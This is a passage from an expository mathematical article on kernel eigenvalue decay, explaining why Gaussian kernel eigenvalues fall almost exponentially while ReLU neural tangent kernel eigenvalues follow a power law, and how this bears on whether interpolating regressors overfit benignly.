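# Eigenvalue decay of Gaussian and neural tangent kernels, and whether interpolating solutions generalise

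## What are a kernel's eigenvalues, and what does it mean to interpolate?

Kernel methods learn a function from examples. The user picks a kernel, a formula that scores how similar two inputs are, and the method predicts the output at a new input from the outputs at similar training inputs. Statisticians worked with kernel methods long before deep learning. Interest in them revived after 2018, when Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that a very wide neural network, trained in the usual way, behaves like a kernel method whose kernel is called the neural tangent kernel.

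Every kernel has a list of positive eigenvalues, which shrink towards zero for the kernels considered here. The rate at which they shrink largely determines which functions the method can represent and how hard it is to fit fine detail. It is also relevant to whether a model can fit its training data perfectly, errors included, and still predict well. Large neural networks often do this, despite the warnings in most classical textbooks, and kernels are the simplest setting for studying when such a fit does harm. The eigenvalues of the smooth Gaussian kernel fall almost exponentially, while those of the neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network (one built from units that compute max(u, 0)) fall only as a power law.

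### Kernels, eigenvalues and Mercer's expansion

A kernel is a symmetric function K(x, z) of two inputs that satisfies one condition: for any inputs x₁, …, xₙ and any real numbers c₁, …, cₙ, the double sum Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) is never negative. Equivalently, the n × n kernel matrix Kₙ, whose entries are the scores K(xᵢ, xⱼ), never has a negative eigenvalue. Two examples matter most:

Gaussian kernel: K(x, z) = exp(−|x − z|²/w²)

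Laplace kernel: K(x, z) = exp(−c|x − z|)

Both equal 1 when the inputs coincide and fall towards 0 as the inputs move apart, with w or c setting the length scale. The Gaussian has a rounded peak, while the Laplace kernel has a kink there. The monograph *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) places both in the Matérn family, whose members differ in a smoothness parameter. The Laplace kernel has smoothness 1/2, and the Gaussian is the limit as smoothness goes to infinity.

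Now suppose that inputs arrive at random from a distribution P. The kernel then defines an integral operator T, which turns a function f into a smoothed version of itself:

(Tf)(x) = ∫ K(x, z) f(z) dP(z)

Certain functions φᵢ pass through this smoothing with nothing altered except their scale, so that Tφᵢ = λᵢφᵢ. These are the eigenfunctions, and the factors λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … > 0 are the kernel eigenvalues. The eigenfunctions are orthonormal, meaning that the average of φᵢφⱼ under P is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. Mercer's theorem, from 1909, rebuilds the kernel out of them:

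K(x, z) = Σᵢ λᵢ φᵢ(x) φᵢ(z)

It holds for a continuous kernel on a closed and bounded set, provided P gives every region of the set positive probability. The eigenvalues and eigenfunctions depend on the data distribution P as well as on the kernel, so a statement about "the eigenvalues of the Gaussian kernel" needs to specify P.

Setting z = x in Mercer's formula and averaging over P shows that the eigenvalues add up to the average of K(x, x), which is 1 for both kernels above. The Gaussian and Laplace kernels therefore differ only in how this sum is divided among the eigenvalues, including how much of it comes from the later ones. If the eigenvalues follow a power law, with λᵢ proportional to i^(−α), then α must be above 1, since otherwise the sum would be infinite.

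### The native space, and why roughness is expensive

Write a function in terms of the eigenfunctions, f = Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ. Its squared norm under the kernel is

‖f‖² = Σᵢ aᵢ²/λᵢ

and the functions for which this sum is finite make up the kernel's native space. (The full name is reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS.) The matching inner product of f with a function g = Σᵢ bᵢφᵢ is Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ/λᵢ. By Mercer's formula the function K(·, x), with x held fixed, has coefficients λᵢφᵢ(x). Its inner product with f is therefore Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x), which is just f(x). This "reproducing property" does most of the work in the next part.

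The division by λᵢ is the important feature of the norm. In the common examples the eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues are the ones that oscillate quickly, so a function with a lot of fine detail has large coefficients exactly where the divisor is tiny. A kernel on the interval from 0 to 1, with the two ends joined, makes this concrete:

K(x, z) = 1 + 2 Σₖ k^(−2s) cos(2πk(x − z)), with k = 1, 2, 3, …

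The identity for the cosine of a difference splits each term into a product of cosines plus a product of sines. So the eigenfunctions are the constant function and the waves √2 cos(2πkx) and √2 sin(2πkx), and both waves of frequency k have eigenvalue k^(−2s). When s = 1, a wave of unit size has squared norm 100 at frequency 10 and 400 at frequency 20. If the eigenvalues fell as e^(−k) instead, these squared norms would be about 22,000 and 485 million.

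A function with finite norm must therefore be smooth, and faster eigenvalue decay requires it to be smoother. *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (Bietti and Bach, 2020) states that, for kernels on the sphere, the native space contains only infinitely differentiable functions if the eigenvalues decay exponentially with frequency. If they decay as a power law, the space also includes functions that have derivatives only up to some finite order.

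### Ridge regression and the minimum-norm interpolant

Given training data (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), kernel ridge regression looks for the function in the native space that minimises

Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + δ‖f‖²

The ridge δ > 0 sets how heavily a large norm is penalised relative to errors on the labels. The space of candidate functions has infinitely many dimensions, but the reproducing property reduces the problem to n dimensions. Any candidate f is a weighted sum of the functions K(·, x₁), …, K(·, xₙ) plus a remainder orthogonal to all of them. By the reproducing property, the remainder's value at a training input xᵢ is its inner product with K(·, xᵢ), which is zero. The remainder therefore adds to the norm without changing the fit, so the best f has the form f = Σⱼ αⱼK(·, xⱼ).

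Substituting this form turns the objective into |Kₙα − y|² + δ αᵀKₙα, where α and y are the lists of coefficients and labels. Setting the derivative to zero gives Kₙ((Kₙ + δI)α − y) = 0, which α = (Kₙ + δI)⁻¹y solves. With v(x) for the list of scores K(x, x₁), …, K(x, xₙ), the prediction is

f(x) = v(x)ᵀ (Kₙ + δI)⁻¹ y

Some authors average the squared errors instead of adding them, and nδ then replaces δ in the matrix. If δ stays fixed as n grows, the two conventions give quite different amounts of regularisation, so papers that seem to disagree about "a constant ridge" may just be using different conventions.

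Let δ shrink to zero. If Kₙ is invertible, as it is for the Gaussian and Laplace kernels whenever the inputs are distinct, the solution tends to

f(x) = v(x)ᵀ Kₙ⁻¹ y

At a training input xⱼ, the list v(xⱼ) is a row of Kₙ, so f(xⱼ) = yⱼ. Among all functions in the native space that pass through every training point, f has the smallest norm, with ‖f‖² = yᵀKₙ⁻¹y. It is therefore called the minimum-norm interpolant. "Ridgeless regression" means the same thing.

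For two training points on a line, with w = c = 1, the kernel matrix has 1 on its diagonal and the score a = K(x₁, x₂) off it. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1 + a, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1 − a. If the labels are ±1, the interpolant therefore has squared norm 2/(1 + a) when they agree and 2/(1 − a) when they differ. Adding a ridge δ multiplies the fitted values for differing labels by (1 − a)/(1 − a + δ).

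| Kernel and distance | a | ‖f‖², labels 1 and 1 | ‖f‖², labels 1 and −1 | Fitted values for labels 1 and −1, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either kernel, distance 1 | 0.368 | 1.46 | 3.16 | ±0.86 |
| Laplace, distance 0.1 | 0.905 | 1.05 | 21.0 | ±0.49 |
| Gaussian, distance 0.1 | 0.990 | 1.01 | 201 | ±0.09 |

At distance 1 the two kernels give the same matrix but different interpolating functions. Halfway between two labels of 1, the Laplace interpolant falls to 0.89 and the Gaussian one rises to 1.14. At distance 0.1 the matrices differ too. Fitting neighbours with opposite labels, which noise tends to produce, takes about ten times as much squared norm under the Gaussian kernel as under the Laplace kernel. A small ridge removes nearly all of the difference between their fitted values under the Gaussian kernel, and about half of it under the Laplace kernel.

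### From the circle to the sphere, and from degree to index

The eigenvalues can be computed exactly when the data have enough symmetry. One example is data spread uniformly on a circle, with a kernel K that depends only on the angle u between its inputs. Applying the operator T to cos(kθ) and shifting the variable of integration gives cos(kθ) times the average of K(u)cos(ku) over all angles u. The sine part cancels because K(u) = K(−u). So each wave cos(kθ) is an eigenfunction, and its eigenvalue is a Fourier coefficient of the kernel.

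On the unit sphere in d dimensions the spherical harmonics take the place of the waves. They are polynomials restricted to the sphere, and their degree k acts as a frequency. Write the kernel as κ(t), where t = xᵀz is the cosine of the angle between the inputs. A classical result, the Funk–Hecke formula, then says that every harmonic of degree k is an eigenfunction under uniform data, and that all harmonics of that degree share one eigenvalue

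μₖ ∝ ∫ κ(t) Pₖ(t) (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2) dt, with t from −1 to 1

where Pₖ is the Legendre polynomial of degree k in d dimensions. The Gaussian and Laplace kernels qualify, since |x − z|² = 2(1 − xᵀz) on the unit sphere. So does the neural tangent kernel of a fully connected ReLU network, as Geifman, Yadav and colleagues (2020), in *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels*, prove. All three kernels then have the same eigenfunctions, and a comparison between them comes down to comparing eigenvalues.

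There is a trap in the counting. Theorems about the sphere usually give the decay in the degree k, while theorems about overfitting use the index i, which counts eigenvalues one at a time. The number of harmonics of degree k is

N(d, k) = ((2k + d − 2)/k) × C(k + d − 3, d − 2)

with C the binomial coefficient. For the ordinary sphere, d = 3, this is 2k + 1. For d = 10 the degrees 0 to 3 contribute 1, 10, 54 and 210 harmonics, so the list is already 275 entries long by the end of degree 3. In general N(d, k) grows as k^(d−2). Adding up the degrees makes i grow as k^(d−1), and so k grows as i^(1/(d−1)), or i^(1/m), where m = d − 1 is the dimension of the sphere itself.

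Decay that looks fast in k can be slow in the index i. Geifman and colleagues prove that the eigenvalues of the Laplace kernel fall as k^(−d), which by index is i^(−d/(d−1)), a power law with α = 1 + 1/m. For d = 3, α is 1.5. For d = 10, k^(−10) seems steep, but α is only about 1.11, barely above 1, where the sum of the eigenvalues would become infinite. Similarly, e^(−Ck) becomes exp(−C i^(1/m)), up to the constant C, and in high dimension this decay becomes substantial only at very large i.

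### The neural tangent kernel in brief

The neural tangent kernel of a network with output f(x; θ) and initial weights θ₀ is the inner product K(x, z) = ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), ∇f(z; θ₀)⟩ in the limit of infinite width, where ∇f(x; θ₀) is the list of derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. It describes training by gradient descent (small steps that each lower the training error) when the weights move so little that f(x; θ₀) + ⟨θ − θ₀, ∇f(x; θ₀)⟩ remains a good approximation to the network. Training is then a linear least-squares problem, and Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, show that gradient descent on such a problem, started from zero, ends at the minimum-norm interpolant. The approximation requires large width, a suitable scaling of the initial weights and a suitable loss. For losses that include the squared error, Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026),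 in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, bound its error by roughly one over the square root of the width, up to logarithmic factors. Their proof uses second derivatives with respect to the weights, so it covers smooth activation functions but not ReLU directly. With the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use, and labels that give one class probability 1, the network's raw outputs grow without limit and the approximation fails. Plenk and colleagues restore it by penalising movement away from θ₀ or by giving every class a positive target probability. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, note that practical networks often operate far from the kernel limit, with internal features that adapt to the task.

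### Label noise and three kinds of overfitting

Suppose each label is yᵢ = g(xᵢ) + εᵢ, where g is the true function and the label noise εᵢ is independent of everything else, with mean zero and variance σ². The test error of a predictor f is the average of (f(x) − y)² over fresh pairs (x, y). Fresh noise can't be predicted, so the lowest possible test error is σ², which f = g attains. This is called the Bayes error, and a predictor's excess error is its test error minus σ². An interpolant has zero error on its training data, so it reproduces every εᵢ. Bartlett and colleagues call this "overfitting", without the usual implication that the predictions are poor.

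*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies methods by the limit of their test error as n grows with the dimension fixed. Overfitting is benign if the error tends to σ², tempered if it tends to a larger finite value, and catastrophic if it tends to infinity.

Nearest-neighbour prediction, which copies the label of the closest training point, is tempered. With plenty of data, the closest point is so near x that its label is g(x) plus its own noise. The noise in the copied label and the noise in the fresh label each contribute σ², so the error tends to 2σ². In one dimension, connecting neighbouring points with straight lines does slightly better. At a fraction t of the way between two points, the prediction has noise variance ((1 − t)² + t²)σ², which averages to 2σ²/3 over t. Adding σ² for the noise in the fresh label gives a total error of 5σ²/3.

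Polynomial interpolation is catastrophic. A polynomial of degree n − 1 can fit any labels at n points on a line, but when the labels are noisy, it swings more and more widely between the points as n increases.

One benign interpolator predicts with a weighted average of all the labels, where the label at xᵢ has weight 1/|x − xᵢ|^d. The weight is infinite at a training point, so the average interpolates. Luc Devroye and colleagues proved in 1998 that the method still reaches the best possible error in the limit. The i-th nearest point lies at a distance of order i^(1/d), so its weight is of order 1/i. The labels' common signal adds up like the sum of 1/i, which grows without bound, while the variance of their independent noise adds up like the sum of 1/i², which stays bounded. Away from the training points, the signal therefore eventually outweighs the noise, though the prediction still has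 a narrow spike at each training point.

How badly the interpolator overfits depends heavily on the exponent. In *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*, Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025) replace the exponent d with an arbitrary β and study classification, where each label is 1 or −1 and is wrong with probability p. When β is above d, the weights have a finite sum, a fixed number of neighbours determines the prediction, and overfitting is tempered, with an error at most proportional to p, up to logarithmic factors. When β is below d, distant points outweigh near ones, and for some true functions the error stays above a constant however small p is.

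Barzilai and colleagues count that last case as catastrophic, although under Mallinar and colleagues' definition a classifier is catastrophic only if it does no better than random guessing. Barzilai and colleagues changed the definition because a predictor that passes through the training points and is constant everywhere else has learned nothing, yet its error can be lower than that of guessing (or, in regression, finite), so the original definition would label it tempered.

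## Why do the eigenvalues of a Gaussian kernel fall almost exponentially?

### An exact calculation on the circle

For uniform data on the unit circle, a kernel's eigenvalues are its Fourier coefficients, and for the Gaussian kernel a classical series supplies them. Take w = 1. Two points separated by an angle u lie at squared distance 2 − 2 cos u, so the kernel equals e^(−2) e^(2 cos u), and

e^(2 cos u) = I₀(2) + 2 Σₖ Iₖ(2) cos(ku), with k = 1, 2, 3, …

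Here Iₖ is the modified Bessel function, and Iₖ(2) is the sum of 1/(j!(j + k)!) over j = 0, 1, 2, … The eigenvalue at frequency k is therefore e^(−2) Iₖ(2), which is about 0.2 at k = 1, 0.0013 at k = 5 and 4 × 10⁻⁸ at k = 10. For large k the j = 0 term dominates, so the eigenvalues approach e^(−2)/k!, and each is roughly 1/k times the one before. This is faster than exponential decay in k, for which the ratio between successive eigenvalues would be constant. By comparison, the Laplace kernel with c = 1 has an eigenvalue of about 0.003 at k = 10.

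Integration by parts explains the gap. Each time we integrate K(u)cos(ku) by parts, we differentiate K once more and gain another factor of 1/k. The Gaussian kernel has derivatives of every order, so its coefficients fall faster than any power of k. The slope of the Laplace kernel jumps at u = 0, which stops the process after two steps and leaves a term of order 1/k². Lee and Javidi (2025), in *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization*, find the same gap in d dimensions, where the Fourier transform of the Gaussian kernel falls at least exponentially with frequency and those of the Matérn kernels fall as a power law.

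All this relies on uniform data and a symmetric domain. Real data offer neither, so a general result needs another argument.

### From a few samples to a few large eigenvalues

Belkin (2018), in *Approximation beats concentration*, supplies one. It applies to kernels that depend only on the distance between inputs and are smooth in a specific sense. Write the kernel as a function F(r) of the squared distance r = |x − z|². For some constant M, the derivatives of F must satisfy

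|F^(l)(r)| ≤ l! M^l for all r > 0 and all sufficiently large l

Under this condition, the Taylor series of F around any point r > 0 converges up to a distance of about 1/M. The Gaussian kernel satisfies the condition because the l-th derivative of F(r) = exp(−r/w²) has magnitude at most w^(−2l), without the factor l!. The inverse multiquadric kernel, (c² + |x − z|²)^(−α) with α > 0, also satisfies it, for any M above 1/c². The Laplace kernel does not satisfy it, because as a function of r it is exp(−c√r), whose slope becomes infinite as r approaches 0.

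The proof starts from a theorem in Holger Wendland's textbook on scattered data approximation. Suppose we know a function f in the native space only at n points of a bounded region Ω. Let h be the largest distance from any point of Ω to the nearest of these n points, and let s be the minimum-norm interpolant of the n values. Then

|f(x) − s(x)| ≤ C′ exp(−C/h) ‖f‖ for every x in Ω

where the positive constants C and C′ depend on the kernel and the region but not on f. (Below, their values may change from one line to the next.)

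In one dimension, the standard error formula for polynomial interpolation shows why so few samples are enough. Karvonen (2022), in *Approximation in Hilbert spaces of the Gaussian and related analytic kernels*, applies it to a polynomial that interpolates f at n points x₁, …, xₙ in [−1, 1]. The error at x is the n-th derivative of f at some intermediate point, divided by n! and multiplied by (x − x₁)…(x − xₙ). If f has norm 1 in the native space of the Gaussian kernel, its n-th derivative grows only like √(n!), up to factors exponential in n. Dividing by n! leaves an error of order 1/√(n!), again up to exponential factors.

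Belkin now places the n points on a grid. Halving the spacing of a grid in d dimensions requires 2^d times as many points, so h is of order n^(−1/d). The values of f on the grid therefore determine f to within C′ exp(−C n^(1/d)) ‖f‖.

The next step applies this to the outputs of the integral operator T. If g = Σᵢ gᵢφᵢ, then Tg = Σᵢ λᵢgᵢφᵢ, and by the formula for the native-space norm

‖Tg‖² = Σᵢ λᵢ²gᵢ²/λᵢ = Σᵢ λᵢgᵢ² ≤ λ₁ Σᵢ gᵢ²

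The largest eigenvalue λ₁ is at most B, the largest value of K(x, x), because all the eigenvalues together add up to the average of K(x, x). So T turns any g of mean square 1 into a function of norm at most √B, which the grid values determine almost completely. Let Tₙg be the minimum-norm interpolant of Tg on the grid. It is a weighted sum of the n functions K(·, x₁), …, K(·, xₙ), so the outputs of Tₙ fill at most n dimensions. In other words, Tₙ has rank n. For every g of mean square 1, the root-mean-square difference between Tg and Tₙg is below

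η = C′√B exp(−C n^(1/d))

An operator this close to one of rank n can't have more than n eigenvalues of size η or above. Suppose that T had n + 1. The corresponding eigenfunctions span n + 1 dimensions, and Tₙ has rank n, so some combination v of them, with mean square 1, satisfies Tₙv = 0. But Tv has root mean square at least η, since every eigenvalue involved is at least η. Then Tv and Tₙv differ by at least η, a contradiction. It follows that, for every i,

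λᵢ ≤ C′√B exp(−C i^(1/d))

The same ingredients give a slightly better bound by a shorter route. Some nonzero combination f of the first n + 1 eigenfunctions vanishes at all n grid points, because n linear conditions on n + 1 coefficients always have a nonzero solution. The interpolant of f is zero, so the interpolation error is f itself, and its root mean square is at most C′ exp(−C n^(1/d)) ‖f‖. Since ‖f‖² is at most the mean square of f divided by λₙ₊₁, it follows that λₙ₊₁ is at most the square of C′ exp(−C n^(1/d)). This doubles the constant in the exponent but doesn't change the form of the bound. *Asymptotic analysis in multivariate worst case approximation with Gaussian kernels* (2023) gives the underlying identity, which is that the smallest possible worst-case error from n pieces of information is exactly √λₙ₊₁.

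### One bound for every data distribution

The constants C and C′ do not depend on the distribution P of the inputs, so they are the same for uniform data, tightly clustered data and any other data inside Ω. P determines how the mean square weights different parts of Ω, but Wendland's bound holds at every point and so covers every weighting. P also affects λ₁, but λ₁ ≤ B for every P. The grid used in the proof does not depend on where the data lie.

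P can put probability 1/n on each of n training inputs. The operator T then becomes the matrix Kₙ/n, so the theorem bounds the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix, whether or not the inputs are a random sample. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the matrix. With a million evenly spaced points on the circle and w = 1, only 35 eigenvalues of Kₙ/n exceed 10⁻¹⁶, roughly the relative precision of standard computer arithmetic, so on a computer the matrix behaves almost as if it had rank 35.

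To reach a given accuracy δ, we solve C′ exp(−C n^(1/d)) = δ for n, which gives a rank of order (log(1/δ))^d. *Rank of Matrices Arising out of Singular Kernel Functions* (2025) gets the same dependence on δ by replacing the kernel function with a polynomial interpolant, and again the rank does not depend on the size of the matrix.

The eigenfunctions, unlike the bound, depend strongly on P, and Belkin notes that the leading ones can reveal clusters in the data. Ω also has to be bounded, and its size affects the constants, because stretching the region tenfold has the same effect as making the kernel ten times narrower.

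### Approximation against concentration

Statisticians usually relate the eigenvalues of a kernel matrix to those of T through concentration inequalities, which limit how far a random sample can stray from what one expects of it. For n independent inputs, a standard result of this kind is

|λᵢ(sample) − λᵢ(P)| ≤ C/√n

with the same C for every i. With a million inputs and C = 1, the right-hand side is 0.001. For the eigenvalue at k = 10 in the circle example, which is 4 × 10⁻⁸, such a bound is useless. Belkin's theorem does much better there, since it places both eigenvalues between 0 and C′ exp(−C i^(1/d)), and so they can't differ by more than that. This is what "approximation beats concentration" means. Belkin conjectures that it helps to explain why concentration bounds on kernel methods often turn out too pessimistic in practice.

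The eigenvalues fall much more slowly in higher dimensions. If both of Belkin's constants are set to 1 for illustration, exp(−i^(1/d)) falls below 0.001 at i = 7 in one dimension, at i = 48 in two and at i = 330 in three. In ten dimensions, i must reach about 250 million, but a matrix built from a million inputs has only a million eigenvalues. Belkin therefore restricts the claim to moderate dimension.

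Nor does approximation beat every form of concentration. Araya Valdivia (2018), in *Relative concentration bounds for the spectrum of kernel matrices*, proves bounds in which the error scales with the eigenvalue itself. With probability at least 1 − a, the difference is at most a constant times

λᵢ √(V log(R/a)/n)

R is the number of leading eigenvalues one has to keep for the rest to be small compared with λᵢ, and V is the maximum of the sum of the squares of the first R eigenfunctions. For uniform data on the circle and the eigenvalue at k = 10, both equal 21. With a million inputs and a = 0.05, the formula gives a relative error of about 1%, up to the unspecified constant. This is more informative than an upper bound because it bounds the eigenvalue from below as well as above. But it requires independent inputs and a sample size above a threshold that depends on i, while Belkin's bound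 requires neither.

### Why published rates differ

The literature gives several formulas for the eigenvalue decay of a Gaussian kernel. Most are correct, but they seem to contradict each other because they apply to different domains or bound the eigenvalues from one side only.

| Setting | i-th eigenvalue, up to constants | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Torus of dimension m, periodic Gaussian, uniform data | exp(−c i^(2/m)) | Exact order |
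| Sphere of dimension m, uniform data | exp(−c i^(1/m) log i) | Exact order |
| Normally distributed data in d dimensions | exp(−c i^(1/d)) | Exact order |
| Bounded region in d dimensions, any data | exp(−c i^(1/d)) | Upper bound |
| Unit cube in d dimensions, density bounded above and away from zero | exp(−c i^(1/d) log i) | Upper bound |
| Same cube and densities | exp(−c i^(2/d)) | Lower bound |

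The torus rate comes from a Fourier calculation. The Fourier transform of a Gaussian is another Gaussian, proportional to exp(−w²|ω|²/4) at frequency ω. A torus is a box whose opposite faces are joined, and the eigenvalues of a Gaussian repeated periodically on it are, up to a constant, the values of this transform at whole-number frequencies. The number of these frequencies with length below R grows as R^m. The length |ω| of the i-th shortest frequency therefore grows as i^(1/m), and the |ω|² in the exponent grows as i^(2/m).

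A circle is a one-dimensional torus, but the eigenvalues in the opening example decayed like 1/k! rather than exp(−k²/4) because the two kernels measure distance differently. The periodic Gaussian uses distance along the circle, while exp(−|x − z|²) uses the straight chord. Their Fourier coefficients differ because the two functions grow at different rates when u becomes complex. For any v > 0, the coefficient at frequency k is at most e^(−kv) times the largest absolute value of the kernel at the points u + iv. The periodic Gaussian grows like e^(v²), so v = k/2 gives the smallest bound, exp(−k²/4). The chord version grows like exp(e^v), so the smallest bound is at v = log k, which gives exp(k − k log k), about 1/k!. At k = 10 and w = 1, the periodic kernel's eigenvalue is 4 × 10⁻¹², ten thousand times smaller than the chord kernel's.

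Ha Quang Minh, Partha Niyogi and Yuan Yao extended the circle formula to spheres in 2006. On the unit sphere in d dimensions, the eigenvalue of degree k is

μₖ = Γ(d/2) w^(d−2) e^(−2/w²) I_(k+d/2−1)(2/w²)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. For large k this falls like w^(−2k)/Γ(k + d/2), again faster than any geometric sequence in k. Because k grows as i^(1/m), the rate by index is exp(−c i^(1/m) log i). Castro, Jordão and Peron (2017), in *Super-exponential decay rates for eigenvalues and singular values of integral operators*, prove similarly fast decay for a wider class of very smooth kernels on the sphere.

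The logarithm in this rate appears only for very smooth kernels such as the Gaussian. Scetbon and Harchaoui (2020), in *A Spectral Analysis of Dot-product Kernels*, write a kernel on the sphere as a power series Σₖ bₖtᵏ in the cosine t = xᵀz and derive the eigenvalue decay from the coefficients bₖ. For the Gaussian kernel, the coefficients fall like (2/w²)^k/k!, and the factorial produces the logarithm. For the kernel 1/(2 − t), the coefficients fall only geometrically, and the paper proves upper and lower bounds on the eigenvalues that both have the form exp(−c i^(1/m)), with no logarithm. Since |x − z|² = 2 − 2t on the sphere, 1/(2 − t) equals 2/(2 + |x − z|²), an inverse multiquadric. Belkin's rate has to cover both kernels, so it can't include the logarithm.

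Belkin points out that the logarithm can be restored if we consider only the Gaussian kernel. Dommel and Lakshmanan (2025), in *Uniform convergence for Gaussian kernel ridge regression*, do this on the unit cube, also by interpolating on a grid, and obtain the upper bound exp(−c i^(1/d) log i). Dommel and Pichler (2024), in *On the Approximation of Kernel functions*, prove a lower bound of order exp(−c i^(2/d)). This has the same exponent as on the torus, but on the cube it only limits how fast the eigenvalues can decay. There is a wide gap between the upper and lower bounds.

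Karvonen's work closes it in one dimension. For uniform data on the interval from −1 to 1, the squared approximation error gives

λₙ₊₁ ≤ C e^(2√(2n)/w) / ((2w²)^n n!)

Karvonen's stated lower bounds are for approximations built from function values or from derivatives at a single point, so they don't directly limit the eigenvalues, but one of the lemmas does. For functions of the form exp(−x²/w²)p(x), where p is a polynomial of degree at most n, the lemma bounds the squared norm by a constant times (2w²)^n n! times the mean square. These functions form a space of dimension n + 1, so some nonzero function in it is orthogonal to the first n eigenfunctions. The squared norm of that function is at least its mean square divided by λₙ₊₁. Together, these inequalities give λₙ₊₁ ≥ C/((2w²)^n n!), which matches the upper bound except for the factor e^(2√(2n)/w), which is small compared with n!.

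The Gaussian kernel on a cube is a product of one-dimensional kernels, so for uniform data its eigenvalues are products of the one-dimensional eigenvalues. Counting these products gives upper and lower bounds of the form exp(−c i^(1/d) log i) on the i-th eigenvalue. If the data instead have a density of at least p > 0 everywhere on the cube, each eigenvalue is at least p times its value for uniform data, so the lower bound carries over. The rate of Dommel and Lakshmanan is therefore correct on the cube, apart from the constant c. The torus formula, which people often use as a heuristic for bounded regions, overestimates how fast the eigenvalues decay.

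The eigenvalues decay more slowly when the inputs are normally distributed than when they lie on an interval, because normally distributed inputs can fall arbitrarily far out and functions can vary there too. In one dimension, with w = 1 and inputs from the standard normal distribution, the eigenvalues are exactly 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. In d dimensions the eigenvalues are products of d such numbers, so they decay as exp(−c i^(1/d)), the form that *Safe Active Learning for Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2022) uses as an upper bound.

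Even when a bound has the right form, its explicit constants are often much worse than the true ones. According to Karvonen, the general theorem behind Belkin's proof gives an error of exp(−γ n log n) for n equally spaced points on an interval, with γ no larger than 1/48. The correct value is 1/2. Ignoring lesser factors, one would need about 170 points to guarantee an error of 10⁻⁸ by the general theorem, although about 14 are enough. *Non-asymptotic spectral bounds on the ε-entropy of kernel classes* (2022) proves an explicit eigenvalue bound on the same interval, λₙ₊₁ < 8(2n/e)^(−n/2) w^(−n). Apart from lesser factors, this is the square root of the true order.

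The most recent result obtains the same exponent by approximating functions with sums of N cosines that have random frequencies. *Spectral Convergence of Random Feature Method in Multiple Dimensions* (Ming and Yu, 2026) shows that when the frequencies follow a Gaussian-type distribution, which corresponds to a Gaussian kernel, and the target function is comparably smooth, the error falls as exp(−c M^(1/d) log M), where M = N/log N. The paper also proves that the singular values of the matrices in this method fall faster than exponentially. This fast decay lets a few functions approximate the target accurately, but it also makes the linear equations for their coefficients extremely sensitive to rounding.

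### Kernel width and nested native spaces

Belkin leaves the constants unspecified, and the width w is hidden inside them. On the circle its effect is easy to compute, because the eigenvalue at frequency k is e^(−2/w²) Iₖ(2/w²):

| Width w | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | Eigenvalues above 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ | 11 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.0013 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 17 |
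| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.029 | 0.0004 | 29 |

The eigenvalues always add up to 1, so narrowing the kernel raises the high-frequency eigenvalues and lowers the low-frequency ones by the same total. For small w, the eigenvalues are nearly equal up to a frequency of about 1/w and fall steeply after that. On the interval, halving w multiplies the factor (2w²)^(−n) in λₙ₊₁ by 4^n, but for any fixed width the factorial eventually outgrows this factor. The near-exponential fall therefore happens at every fixed width, and the width only determines where it begins. This no longer holds if w shrinks as the sample grows, because the constants then change with the sample size.

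The width also changes which functions belong to the native space, and it does so in one direction only. If K(x, z) = ψ(x − z) for all inputs in d-dimensional space, the native-space norm has a second formula in terms of Fourier transforms, which a hat denotes:

‖f‖² = (2π)^(−d/2) ∫ |f̂(ω)|²/ψ̂(ω) dω

For a Gaussian of width w, ψ̂ is proportional to w^d exp(−w²|ω|²/4). Take two widths w₁ > w₂. The narrower kernel has the broader transform, and its ψ̂ is at least (w₂/w₁)^d times that of the wider kernel at every frequency. Dividing by it gives

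‖f‖ under width w₂ ≤ (w₁/w₂)^(d/2) × ‖f‖ under width w₁

Belkin proves that every function in the wider kernel's native space therefore also lies in the narrower kernel's space. In ten dimensions, halving the width multiplies such a function's norm by at most 32. Some functions in the narrower kernel's space are not in the wider kernel's, because the ratio of the narrower kernel's transform to the wider kernel's grows without limit at high frequencies. For example, a Gaussian bump of width v has finite norm under the kernel of width w only if v is greater than w/√2.

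Belkin expects that combining Gaussian kernels of several widths, which people sometimes do in the hope of a richer model, will give results much like those from a single narrow kernel. The native space of a sum of kernels consists of sums of functions from the separate spaces. Since these spaces are nested, the combined kernel can represent exactly the same functions as its narrowest kernel. The wider kernels only lower the norm of some functions.

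## Why do the eigenvalues of neural tangent kernels fall slowly, and does depth matter?

The eigenvalues of a Gaussian kernel fall fast because the kernel is smooth everywhere. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) of a ReLU network has a kink where its two inputs coincide, much like the kink in the Laplace kernel. On the sphere, the form of this kink determines how fast the eigenvalues fall. Extra layers make the kink sharper but don't change its form, so they don't change the rate of decay.

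### The kink in a two-layer network's kernel

Take a network with one hidden layer of q ReLU units,

f(x) = √(2/q) Σⱼ vⱼ max(wⱼᵀx, 0)

with independent standard normal weights at the start of training. Researchers usually call this a two-layer network, because it has two layers of weights. The derivative of the output with respect to vⱼ is √(2/q) max(wⱼᵀx, 0). The derivative with respect to wⱼ is √(2/q) vⱼx if unit j is active, meaning that wⱼᵀx > 0, and zero otherwise. The NTK is the inner product of these derivatives at two inputs x and z, as q goes to infinity. For inputs on the unit sphere at an angle θ, whose cosine is u = xᵀz, it equals

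K(x, z) = u κ₀(u) + κ₁(u)

κ₀(u) = 1 − θ/π

κ₁(u) = (1 − θ/π) cos θ + (sin θ)/π

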